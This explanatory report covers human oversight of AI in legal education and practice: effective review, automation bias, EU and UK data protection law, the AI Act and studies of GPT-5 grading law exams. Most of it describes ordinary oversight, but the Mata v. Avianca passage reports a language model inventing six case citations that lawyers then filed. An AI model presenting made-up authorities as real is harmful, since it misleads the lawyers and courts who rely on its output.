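# Human oversight of AI-assisted grading, recommendations and advice in legal education and practice

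## What does it mean to control a decision that AI helped to make?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system's outputs and can correct, reject or stop them. Law schools, courts and law firms need this oversight because AI systems now do work that people used to do alone, while rules in most places still leave the decision to a person.

A law professor opens an exam script and sees a proposed grade of 14 out of 20. A language model, a program that generates text, worked out the grade from the rubric, which lists the criteria an answer must meet and the credit each one earns. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial reads a risk score, a numerical estimate, based on the defendant's record, of the chance of a missed court date or a new offence. A lawyer receives a brief, due the next morning, that an AI tool has researched and drafted. Each of these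 people is a reviewer, someone who must approve, change or reject an AI output. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from what the AI proposed.

All of them have formal authority, which is the right to decide. Effective control also requires the reviewer to be able to notice an error and act on it. The professor may be free to enter any grade but have no realistic chance of noticing that 14 is wrong.

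People can have the right to override an algorithm but be unable to use that right in practice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the right to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

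In a case closer to the courts, Durham's police force in England introduced a tool in 2017 that graded suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of over-reliance. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of over-reliance, since officers should often agree with a good tool. But a record of agreement doesn't show whether the officer checked the case. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to design their oversight as if the system were deciding alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst outcome as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

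### Where the person stands

In the most demanding arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, a person must approve every output before it takes effect. For example, no grade reaches a student until the professor has signed it off. A human on the loop monitors a process that runs by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong, so grades go out on schedule unless the professor stops one. A human over the loop sets the rules and reviews the overall results. A faculty committee in that position might approve the rubric, decide which scripts must go to a human examiner, and compare grade distributions at the end of term.

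The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used loosely. In 2019, the EU's expert group on AI described a human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable (wording reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*). Being able to intervene is different from having to approve. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the terms by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no decision comes out, but is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the output takes effect anyway. By this test, a mandatory signature is a gate even if signing has become routine, and a period in which the professor may veto a grade is a switch.

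Baum and Laux class both rule-setting and later review as ways of being on the loop, rather than as a separate position. The practical point in their scheme is timing. A professor who reviews a batch of grades the night before release can still correct an individual student's grade, while an audit a month later can only improve the next exam. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives a teaching example of later review, in which tutors periodically read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on the AI's answers, which the students have already read.

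Each position has its own weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). People who approve every output start to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high. People who monitor lose focus over time, and frequent alerts wear them out. People who look only at totals discover harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, and a later checklist from the EDPS (2026) also asks for oversight in proportion to the risk. In a law school, that could mean that someone signs every failing grade but only occasionally checks ungraded practice quizzes.

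The judge with the risk score is a gate, because there is no release order until the judge makes one. A judge who must act can still reach a view in different ways, and Baum and Laux draw a separate distinction between them. In some arrangements, the person forms a judgment independently and then compares it with the system's. In others, the person's judgment depends on the system's picture of the case and could not have had the same content without it. Two judges with identical powers over identical cases can differ in this respect, and the value of a human check often depends on it.

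### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer therefore needs more than the right position. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a reviewer does this effectively if and only if four conditions are met.

**Causal power** is the ability to change the outcome. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues suggest it may be enough for the reviewer to be able to disregard or overwrite the tool's recommendation and then report the problem to the provider. Oversight of school exam grading in the United Kingdom lacked this power in 2020. The exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according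 to the EDPS the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it. Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have used a tool that estimates the likelihood of severe violence by an intimate partner. The EDPS cites reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the tool's results and were unsure how to weigh its scores in their decisions.

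Time also limits access. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was a workshop and not a real marking session, but a law exam essay takes minutes just to read, so a comparable time limit would make checking even harder.

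**Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying focused on the task. A professor approving the hundred and fiftieth proposed grade late at night may have all the relevant power and knowledge and still fail this condition. The failure need not be the professor's fault, since Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

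**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the other people affected. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who lacks them, a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary incentives can cause similar harm without malice. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices. Officials were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management targets rewarded volume. The EDPS recounts that many officials processed the notices without proper review.

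Sterz and colleagues leave training and expertise off the list because they regard competence as something that helps a person meet the conditions, not as a condition of its own. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If that is right, a court or law school that withholds one of them cannot fairly blame the reviewer for the resulting error. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the account does not say how much of it a given setting requires. An institution has to decide that before it assigns anyone 200 scripts.

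### How reviewers go wrong, and what it costs

Reviewers can err by trusting AI output too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experience does not reliably protect against it. In a 2023 radiology study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested classifications labelled as AI output. Where the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both senior and junior readers. The study was medical, but the same mechanism applies in other fields. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely when a system usually performs well, because it is then rational for reviewers to give their time to something else.

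*Anchoring* occurs when a number or answer that a person has already seen pulls their own judgment toward it. Unlike automation bias, it can affect a reviewer who checks with great care. A professor who would have given a script 10 sees the proposed 14, reads every page, and settles on 13. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high risk score makes a judge selectively aware of the facts that fit it. Forming a view before seeing the score seems to counter the effect at least partly.

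*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgment. They override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. These overrides receive less attention than missed errors, perhaps because they look like diligence.

Some simple arithmetic shows why both kinds of mistake matter. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, and *w* the wrong-override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then

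*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose a professor reviews 200 scripts with a catch rate of 60% and a wrong-override rate of 5%.

| | AI wrong on 10% of scripts | AI wrong on 2% of scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades before review | 20 | 4 |
| Errors the professor catches | 12 | 2.4 |
| Errors the professor misses | 8 | 1.6 |
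| Correct grades the professor spoils | 9 | 9.8 |
| Wrong grades after review | 17 | 11.4 |

Review reduces the weaker AI system's errors from 20 to 17, but the same professor, working in the same way, raises the better system's errors from 4 to about 11. These numbers are illustrative. The formula also assumes that a reviewer corrects every error they catch, and it treats every grade as either right or wrong, which makes essay marking seem more exact than it is.

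Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *w*/(*w* + *d*), which is about 7.7% for this professor. In the second case, where *e* is 2%, a higher catch rate would not be enough, because a professor who caught all 4 errors would still spoil 9.8 correct grades. To avoid adding errors overall at the current catch rate, the professor would have to spoil no more than about 1.2% of the correct grades, or two or three scripts.

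In practice, the three quantities are not independent. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. A professor who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also wrongly change more correct grades. The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves, because people check a reliable system less. Estimating *d* and *w* requires experiments with real reviewers.

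The balance also depends on the task. A lawyer who looks up whether a cited case exists will rarely strike out a genuine one, so *w* is close to zero and the check is worth making even if the drafting tool seldom errs. A marker deciding whether an essay deserves 13 or 14 cannot look up the answer in this way.

### Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

People expect other things besides accuracy from a judge, an examiner or a lawyer. If accuracy were the only purpose of a human decision, the arithmetic would seem to support dropping the reviewer once the AI is accurate enough. It would also be hard to answer the critics, whose work Sterz and colleagues survey, who find it ironic that the people whose imperfections an AI system was meant to overcome end up supervising it.

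One of them is reasons for the decision. Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition of accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. A high risk score is an estimate based on a defendant's record. Even if accurate, it does not explain why the judge who heard the defendant chose detention over release. Similarly, a student who fails an exam is owed an explanation of what the answer lacked.

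Requiring reviewers to file a report only when they override the AI can backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may let a wrong output stand because they doubt they can justify changing it. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. This takes time on every case, including the easy ones.

Someone also has to answer for the result. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York in 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A court can question the lawyers who signed such a brief, but not the software. But an organisation should not use an employee's signature to shift blame onto that employee. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an employee at a lender who reviews some three hundred AI proposals a day and approves account freezes that turn out to be discriminatory.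 They argue that the lender remains accountable and that the employee is a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for a person whose role in the process is to absorb the blame. They present this as a proposition rather than settled law because, they write, no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that delegates work to an AI agent and the person who reviews that work. By the same reasoning, a law school would be accountable for a bad grade that an overloaded examiner approved without proper scrutiny.

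Finally, the affected person needs to be able to contest the decision. The EDPS asks for explanations clear enough that people can understand, review and challenge decisions about them. Helping the reviewer is a separate purpose. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written case descriptions, and their accuracy dropped when a wrong machine recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation. An explanation that gives a student grounds for appeal might also make the professor who sees it first less likely to notice an error.

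Contesting a decision also requires a person who can listen and change the result. A student may have made a sound argument that the rubric does not cover, and someone has to be able to recognise that it is sound. This reason alone does not require a human decision on every script, because a school could let the AI's grade stand unless the student appeals. But an appeal is useful only if the person who hears it has the time to read the script and the power to change the grade, and students who do not suspect an error will not appeal.

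## What does the law require of the human who decides?

At least in Europe, the law already requires much of what people can demand of a human decision-maker. Data protection law restricts decisions that no person really made. The EU's AI Act regulates the tools and the institutions that use them, while examination law, which is strictest in Germany, regulates the examiner's work. None of these rules specifies how many scripts one person can properly review in a given time.

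### When a signed decision still counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data, which includes a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Failing a bar exam clearly meets the last condition because it keeps the candidate out of the profession, but a mark on a practice quiz does not.

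Article 22 works as a prohibition, although it uses the word "right", so an institution can break it even if no student complains. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

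These exceptions look hard to use for exams. A law school would struggle to call automated grading necessary when professors have always graded by hand, and consent means little if a student who refuses cannot get a degree. Legislation is a more plausible basis for automated grading. Without such legislation, a school that wants to use AI for grades that count needs a person who is really involved in the grading.

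The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, is about credit rather than exams. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. On that view, she could not get a full explanation from either company, because the lender had made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA knew but had not decided anything.

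The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision, at least when the party that receives the score draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

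A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog calls this the least obvious step in the judgment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refusal of credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. It was less clear whether a score is itself a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave to answer that question. The holding therefore depends on how lenders use the score, and the result might have been different if they had often ignored it.

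The professor was shown a proposed grade of 14 out of 20 and entered 14. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading law exams and of the law that governs them, concludes that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given risks making a solely automated decision. If an outside company calculates the grade on its own account and the university relies on it, the case closely resembles SCHUFA. More often, the university will run the tool itself or hire a company to run it for the university. The university is then the only decision-maker, and the case depends on whether the professor's involvement was meaningful. An unchanged grade does not settle that, because a record of agreement, like that of the Durham police officers, does not show whether anyone checked.

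In SCHUFA, the Court inferred strong reliance from the fact that lenders nearly always followed a low score. The same inference could be drawn against a professor who reads every script and usually agrees with the tool, but it would be weaker, because an examiner has the whole script and can judge it without the tool, whereas a lender generally receives a score without the information behind it. This distinction depends on the examiner having read the script, which marginal notes or a grade recorded before seeing the tool's proposal would help to show. Nagl regards it as unsettled what counts as substantive review, so a cautious university would keep such evidence.

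### The right to an explanation

A person who wants to contest an automated decision first has to understand it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it disclosed even suggested that she was creditworthy.

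Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. However complex the system is, the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

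Companies also cannot use trade secrets as a general excuse for withholding information. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

For a failed exam, a useful explanation might be that the answer would have passed if it had dealt with the limitation period. Unlike a credit formula, a language model can write a fluent justification for a grade after producing it, and that justification may not reflect how the grade came about. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so such a justification might not satisfy it. A rubric with a separate result for each criterion would be easier to defend, because the student could at least see how the points add up.

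The Court recognised this right for decisions under Article 22, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. A student whose professor carefully reviewed an AI proposal may therefore be unable to rely on the judgment to find out what the AI contributed. The AI Act will partly fill this gap.

### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes and those intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts.

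The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission reads these entries. A companion part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

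In education, the draft distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. Only summative uses are high-risk. The entry clearly covers a system that proposes grades for exams counting towards a final result, even if a teacher approves each grade. It also covers a learning assistant that writes progress reports for students if the teacher uses those reports to set grades.

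The company or institution that develops a system (the "provider") cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the class.

There is a real way out in Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system is intended to do one of the following:

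- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make

The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, and the draft calls for a narrow reading. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. A provider also cannot qualify by dividing one influential system into modules that each look harmless, because the draft requires them to be assessed together.

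The Commission's draft limits preparation for a decision to general input, such as references to relevant legal provisions, and excludes a specific recommendation on the case. A proposed grade therefore seems to be more than preparation. Nagl likewise thinks it is unlikely to avoid the high-risk class, because it shapes the decision even when the examiner reviews it. The table gives examples from the draft.

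| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes grades for exams that count | High-risk | Affects the final evaluation |
| Gives students feedback on their pronunciation, not used for grades | Outside the list | Supports learning only |
| Averages existing grades using set weights | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's past grading | Exempt | A person investigates and decides |
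| Drafts judgments for a judge | High-risk | Helps interpret and apply the law |
| Transcribes court hearings | Outside the list | Does not analyse the case |
| Helps a lawyer prepare court submissions | Outside this entry | Lawyers do not act for the court |

Lawyers' tools fall outside the entry for courts because parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same goes for party-hired experts, though court-appointed experts may be covered. Two research tools with the same functions can therefore have different legal status, depending on whether the provider intends them for judges or for law firms. A lawyer who relies on a fabricated citation is accountable mainly under professional rules, which a later section covers.

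The boundary around judicial research is less clear than it appears in the table. A keyword search of case law is not high-risk, but a system that selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case is. Summaries are harder to classify. The draft exempts a public case-law database that summarises decisions and search results, yet treats a judge's tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text as likely to be high-risk. Many current research products could do both. Under the draft, classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a court that uses a general search product to suggest outcomes may be using it in a way its provider never assessed.

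### What the Act asks of designers and institutions

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it or to override it. They must also be able to stop the system safely. The design must help reviewers remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.

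Much of this corresponds to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. But awareness of automation bias is a modest aim. A professor can understand the bias and still miss a wrong grade late at night, just as knowing that a printed price is arbitrary does not stop it from influencing an offer. An on-screen warning might help a provider show that it addressed automation bias, but only a test with real reviewers could establish whether the warning helps them catch more errors.

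The institution that uses the system is the deployer, and Article 26 sets out its duties. A university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs and tell candidates that it uses the system on them. "Support" could be read to include time, and a university that gave one examiner 200 scripts for a single evening would have trouble showing that it had complied, but the Article sets no minimum time per script or maximum caseload. Under Article 27, a public university must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

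Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human made the decision, so a student whose professor carefully reviewed the AI's proposal can still ask what the AI contributed.

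None of this is yet in force for exam grading. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin dated 27 July. Nagl gives the same date for the duties of providers and deployers and for the right to an explanation. The Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which matters to a law faculty that wants to experiment with AI grading without affecting anyone's marks. Until December 2027, European universities that grade with AI work mainly under the GDPR and their own examination law.

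### German law and the examiner's own judgment

German examination law is the strictest example, partly because exams that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. According to Nagl, it requires examiners to become personally and directly acquainted with each script and evaluate it independently. They therefore may not just approve a list of proposed grades, even if the grades are accurate. Each examiner must also apply the same standards to every script on a task, although different examiners may set different standards.

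Candidates have latitude in answering, which German lawyers call *Antwortspielraum*. An examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Courts fully review whether the examiner followed this rule, but they review judgments about persuasiveness or structure only within narrow limits. A defensible answer with weak arguments may still earn fewer points than a strong one.

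A related rule forbids examiners from counting the same error twice. Suppose that an exam concerns the sale of a painting, and the model solution concludes that the parties never made a contract. A candidate argues that they did, then discusses the buyer's rights if the painting is a forgery. An AI system that compares the answer with the model solution may deduct points for the candidate's view of the contract, and again for each later step that the model solution does not contain. The examiner must first decide whether that view is defensible. If it is, it must not count as an error. If it is wrong, the examiner must still judge the later steps without penalising the first mistake again, but can decide how much weight to give a follow-on error.

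This makes the German rules harder to satisfy than a requirement to check the total. Unexpected answers most need a human reader, but a reviewer who compares the AI's points with the rubric could find nothing wrong with their grading. German law also treats a rubric's points scheme as an aid that the examiner may depart from.

If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the original examiners must reconsider their own evaluation. No other body may do this for them, and a written statement of reasons does not replace the reconsideration. The rule assumes that the examiners made their own evaluation. An examiner who only approved the AI's grade would have none to reconsider and would, in effect, be grading the script for the first time.

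However, the law does not require examiners to work in isolation. Nagl notes that federal constitutional law does not forbid an open second correction, in which the second examiner sees the first examiner's grade. A law school might argue by analogy that an examiner may also see an AI proposal before grading. The analogy is incomplete because in an open second correction another person has already read and evaluated the script, and an AI proposal does not supply that human judgment. Even if the arrangement is lawful, seeing the proposal first can still anchor the examiner's grade.

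### Deference in the United States and the new British test

US courts defer to the academic judgment of faculty, so a student who thinks a grade was too harsh will rarely persuade a judge to examine it. But AI could remove the basis for that deference. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), a case about a student's dismissal from a medical programme, the Supreme Court said that judges should not override an academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A professor who approves grades without reading the scripts comes close to that description. The case predates AI grading and did not concern a tool of any kind, so this is an inference from its reasoning. Nagl similarly infers that a professor's evaluation must remain substantive when a model assists.

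The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The wording confirms that a token signature is not enough, but it leaves open how much reading or thinking makes involvement meaningful. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count.

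EU law prohibits significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement unless an exception applies, while UK law generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. The UK restrictions remain tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Data protection law could therefore give an English law school more room than one in the EU to let an AI grade stand unless the student challenges it, though the school's own examination regulations may still require an examiner's decision.

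### Ben Green's objection

All of these rules give a human decision-maker an important role, and Ben Green argues that this is often a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's errors. But the research he reviews suggests that people frequently defer to bad advice, override good advice, or do both. A rule that relies on them to catch errors does not provide the protection it is meant to provide.

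Green also argues that such a rule can make things worse. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The rule thus helps legitimise a tool the agency might otherwise have had to abandon, and moves responsibility from those who chose the tool to the employee who operates it. Poland's job-seeker categories and Australia's Robodebt notices both fit this description.

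Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for this kind of decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green is writing about government, but a law faculty could apply the same idea by testing its examiners on scripts with known errors before letting them approve AI grades.

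One reply to Green's objection is that some reasons for having a human decide do not depend on accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several roles for the human, including giving reasons, taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the person affected. German examination law fits this reply, because it entitles the candidate to an examiner's evaluation even if a model would have been more accurate. The reply answers only part of the objection, because an institution that keeps a human examiner for the sake of dignity should not present that person as proof that the grades are correct. *Humans in the Loop* also warns against adding a human to fix an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together.

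Other scholars accept the evidence of failure but think that better institutions could improve oversight. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes principles for organising it, such as collective decisions, limited mandates and outside review of the overseers. Sterz and colleagues' account also implies that institutions can sometimes remove causes of ineffective oversight, such as lack of time or authority. Whether these measures work for exam grading is an empirical question, so Green's demand for evidence applies to them too.

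The AI Act partly answers the objection about legitimacy. Its high-risk duties include accuracy, robustness and risk management, which apply however good the human reviewer is, and under the Commission's draft a person's sign-off does not by itself lower a tool's risk class. But the Act requires less evidence that human oversight works than Green's proposal does. Under Article 27, a public university must carry out a rights assessment that describes how it will implement human oversight, but the Article does not expressly require a trial showing that the university's examiners catch wrong grades.

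Human grading is far from consistent. In a study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts from a German beginners' mock exam without a shared points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. A faculty that rejects AI assistance until someone proves it safe, without demanding the same proof for human grading, keeps that inconsistency in the meantime. A fair test would compare how the same examiners grade the same scripts with and without the tool. This test is stricter than the AI Act expressly requires, but more lenient than expecting reviewers to catch every error.

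## How can a law teacher keep authority over grades that AI proposes?

Law teachers often disagree about what grade a script deserves, so keeping authority over a grade can't mean defending it as the only correct one. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's grades had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of .58. This means that roughly 58% of the variation in grades came from real differences between the scripts, and the rest came from who was grading and from chance.

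A recent German figure is barely higher. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected case solutions in German law to test AI systems, and three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions blind. A single reviewer's reliability was .63, even though the reviewers shared a list of criteria. Language models had written 15 of the solutions, so the figure does not describe student scripts alone.

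Averaging several graders' scores makes grades much more reliable. The mean of all 17 professors' grades in 1968 had a reliability of .96. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of *k* independent graders is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With a single-grader reliability of .58, the average of two professors' grades would have a reliability of about .73, and the average of three about .81.

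Some of the disagreement comes from things that should not affect a grade. Nagl cites research showing that grades rise with an answer's length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Eric Posner, a law professor there, adds that the marks a professor gives early in a batch influence the later ones. A points scheme reduces the differences but does not remove them. In a German public-law mock exam that Nagl describes, grades for the same script spanned 5.25 points on the 18-point scale among examiners without a scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one.

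But some of the disagreement is legitimate. Posner thinks an exam has a range of reasonable grades and no objective one. A professor's authority is then the right to choose a standard within that range and the duty to apply it to every script. The professor loses that authority if an AI system applies a different standard, or applies the professor's standard badly, and nobody notices.

### How closely GPT-5 matched the professors

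The main American evidence comes from *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), in which six law professors had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade 205 student scripts that professors had already graded. The scripts came from four final exams at highly ranked US law schools, in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. The team kept the method simple enough for any professor to copy. In the best-performing version, the model received the exam question, the student's answer and the professor's rubric.

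They compared the two sets of grades using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the grades lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. According to Nagl's summary, the correlations were between .66 and .80 without the rubric, and between .78 and .93 with a compressed version of it. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation that the two sets have in common, which is 44% for the weakest result without the rubric and 86% for the best result with the compressed version.

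More elaborate methods, such as having the model score each element of the rubric separately or compare scripts in pairs, did not help. The rubric's level of detail did seem to matter, though Nagl treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on four exams.

Cope and colleagues also had a professor regrade one question to see how much a human grader varies. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant. A result from one question cannot show that the model agrees with a professor as closely as the professor's own regrading does. The team also examined the largest discrepancies between human and AI grades and found mistakes by both the professor and the model. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the six researchers, says in the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted in Reuters* (2025) that it is impossible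 to know which did the better job, and that the AI grades may have been more accurate.

Results on German exams are more mixed. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) tested 27 language models on 16 scripts from a timed public-law mock exam and 71 take-home solutions in criminal law. It measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and penalises large differences much more heavily than small ones. Given a sample solution and a rubric, GPT-5 reached .91 in public law, the same as human assistants who used the instructor's rubric. In criminal law it reached only .60.

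The criminal-law scripts were about four times as long as the public-law scripts, and the case was harder. In public law, the instructor who set the exam also wrote the rubric and graded the scripts. In criminal law, research assistants graded from a sample solution, and a legal expert wrote the rubric afterwards. Al Zubaer and colleagues warn that this rubric may not match the instructor's intended weighting. The study cannot separate these causes, but a model that follows a rubric closely will disagree with graders who used a different standard.

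A rough calculation suggests that the rubric also passes on a professor's personal standards. If a model picked up only the qualities that all professors recognise in a script, the correlation between its grades and one professor's could not exceed the square root of that professor's reliability. For a reliability of .58, this limit is about .76, well below the correlation of .93. The comparison is loose, because the 1968 essays were different from the four finals, and a long exam usually gives more reliable grades than a short one. But Posner similarly concludes from the study that the more structured the rubric, the more closely the AI approximates a particular professor's approach. This is useful to a professor who wants to keep control of the standard, but it also means that a high correlation is no evidence that a colleague would have given the same grades.

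### Why a high correlation can hide wrong grades

Suppose a professor gives four scripts 3, 5, 8 and 12 points on the German scale, where 4 is a pass, and an AI system gives them 6, 8, 11 and 15. Pearson's correlation coefficient is exactly 1, yet every AI grade is 3 points too high, and the first student passes instead of failing. The coefficient measures whether the two sets of grades rise and fall together, so it stays the same if the AI's grades are all increased by the same number or multiplied by the same positive number. A model could therefore bunch its grades near the middle of the scale and still score 1.

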